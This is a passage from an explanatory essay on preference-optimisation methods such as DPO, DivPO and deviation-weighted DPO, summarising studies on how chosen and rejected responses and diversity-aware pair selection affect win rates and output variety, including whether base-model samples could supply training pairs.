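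Zephyr was also trained on a third dataset, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to separate the effect of variety from the effect of who wrote the responses. This dataset was also off-policy, but it was less varied than UltraFeedback and of higher quality. In the first round, it raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, it added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on UltraFeedback. The more varied data therefore raised the win rate more in the first round, and the higher-quality data raised it more in the second. Win rate does not measure how varied the model's output is.

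Sun and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing data. A preference model compares responses from the current model with off-policy ones, and developers use whichever source wins more often. The rule predicted the better source in most cases. It failed for the Zephyr model that had first trained on its own responses, where on-policy data scored higher but off-policy data produced the larger gain.

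Raw base-model stories would almost certainly fail this test for a well-aligned model, since they nearly always lost to aligned models' stories in the experiments by Karouzos and colleagues. Base-model samples would be more likely to pass for a model early in alignment, or if they were carefully filtered or refined first.

### Better winners or wider gaps

A poor base-model draft produces a wide gap between the two responses in a pair, which makes the label clear. Pan and colleagues tested how much the gap matters. They started with a Tülu 3 model that had completed supervised fine-tuning and had a 12.7% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. They gathered five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on different combinations.

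| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points. Changing the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9.

A second experiment controlled the gap more closely. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the chosen responses held constant raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that large gaps seem useful mostly because pairs with large gaps tend to have good chosen responses. This may help explain why methods that select for large gaps did well in the study by Melikidze and colleagues.

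Poor base-model drafts are therefore of little use as rejected responses. Judging by these results, they would probably do little harm either, but none of the five benchmarks that Pan and colleagues used measures output diversity. A model could score well on all of them even if it stopped producing unusual jokes, as in the three-joke example.

Good base-model responses could be more useful as winners. Pan and colleagues show that DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses when those responses stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the current model. In their test on UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods reached win rates of 37.6% and 35.8%. If a filtered or refined base-model joke beats the model's usual joke, DPO would mostly teach the model to write jokes like the winner.

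In that case, a developer might skip the comparisons and fine-tune on the good responses directly. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) does something similar. It fine-tunes a model to insert a special marker that opens a more creative passage, in the style of a base model, while keeping the quality of an aligned one. Annotators rated the fine-tuned model's writing more creative than the ordinary aligned model's in 70.3% of cases, though this doesn't establish which text people preferred.

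### Choosing unusual winners

Standard DPO usually pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, regardless of how unusual either is. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) change how developers choose the pairs but keep the same loss. Their method, DivPO, has four steps.

1. The model writes a pool of responses to a prompt.
2. A reward model scores each response.
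3. Responses near the top of the range of scores form one group, and responses near the bottom form another. A setting called $\rho$ determines how much of the range each group covers.
4. The most unusual response in the top group becomes the chosen one, and the most typical response in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

Suppose the scores for a pool of coffee jokes run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%. Jokes that score 7 or more can be chosen, and jokes that score 3 or less can be rejected. A gap year joke at 7.5 would then be chosen over a police report joke at 10 if the gap year joke was rarer. DivPO can measure rarity by a response's probability under the model, by how common its words are in the pool, or by asking a language model.

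In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The researchers sampled 10,000 outputs and divided the number of different names, places or jobs by the number of outputs in the right format.

| Version of the model | Average share of different answers | Outputs in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 20.4% | 99.3% |
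| DivPO on a fixed dataset, by word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DPO on fresh responses throughout training | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO on fresh responses, by word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The original model's 24.1% overstates its variety, because it comes from fewer than half as many valid outputs, and repeats become more common with more outputs. The low figure for DPO on fresh responses shows a drawback of on-policy data. The data for the model's next step becomes less varied as its outputs do.

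The researchers also had the model suggest five keywords for a story with a given title. They trained it on 5,000 titles, with 100 responses to each. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's keywords were 74.6% more diverse than standard DPO's, with a 6.4% drop in reward. The gain was smaller in stories the original Llama model wrote from the keywords. Stories from DivPO's keywords had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's, and 6% more than those from the original model's.

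All the candidates came from the model in training. Base-model samples could replace them, because the selection rule works on any pool, but the developer would need to filter them first to avoid problems. Suppose the aligned model's jokes score between 6 and 8, and one base-model sample, a fragment of a recipe, scores −12. The range is 20 points wide, so with $\rho$ at 30%, any response above 2 can be chosen and only responses below −6 can be rejected. Every aligned joke could then be chosen, and the fragment would always be the rejected response.

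Measuring rarity by the aligned model's own probabilities would also heavily favour base-model text. Almost any base-model response that passed the reward threshold would count as the rarest, so a single scoring error could make a bad draft the chosen response.

*DIVE* (2025) deals with this danger by removing extreme outliers from the pool before it selects varied examples. In its preliminary experiments, the trained model's variety depended more on variety in the selected examples than on variety in the whole pool. An outlier filter would catch recipe fragments, but it might also remove a very original joke. A developer who pays human raters could make a similar selection before collecting votes. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) selects a few varied, good responses from a large pool and spends the annotation budget only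 on those.

### Giving unusual winners more weight

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary pairs but multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the chosen response's deviation, which is its average distance from the other responses to the same prompt. Pairs with more unusual chosen responses therefore have more influence on training.

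For example, if two of three stories are 0.2 apart and the third is 0.8 from both, the similar stories each have a deviation of 0.5 and the unusual one has 0.8. A pair that the unusual story wins therefore counts 1.6 times as much as a pair that a similar one wins. In the three-joke example, when the unusual joke beats the typical one, a step 1.6 times as large would raise the unusual joke from 9% to about 33% instead of 21%. The method needs at least three responses per prompt, because two responses are always equally far from each other.

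The training stories came from a Reddit forum where people post writing prompts and others reply with stories, and readers' upvotes were used to measure quality. Chung and colleagues report that the output of their best model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, was about as diverse as the human-written dataset and similar in quality to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the method increased diversity by 23% and lowered quality scores by 5%. Quality fell when there were too few stories per prompt, but the researchers fixed this by adjusting the objective or using better stories.

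This is the best evidence here that a model can learn variety from text it would rarely write, since people wrote the stories and other people voted on them. But the forum's writers were trying to answer the prompt, and readers voted for the stories they liked. A base model's samples have neither advantage until somebody filters and rates them.

If base-model samples were added to the pool, a losing draft would get no extra weight, because only the winner's deviation counts. It would still affect the other weights. For example, adding a recipe fragment at a distance of 1 from all three stories would reduce the unusual story's advantage from 1.6 times to 1.3 times. A careless vote for a garbled draft would do more damage, because that draft would probably have the highest deviation in the pool.

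A weaker model can be a good source of variety for a stronger one. *Diverse, not Short* trained on only 3,000 preference pairs, selected to balance diversity, quality and length, and found that the 7B version of OLMo-2 could act as a "diversity teacher" for the 13B version. A base model might be able to do the same, as long as its selected responses are good enough.

All these methods encourage only the kind of variety that developers measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that even after training designed to preserve diversity, stories became more alike in their emotional arcs and types of opening. A developer who wants different kinds of story would need to check for them directly, because stories with rare words or distant embeddings may still all begin and develop in the same way.
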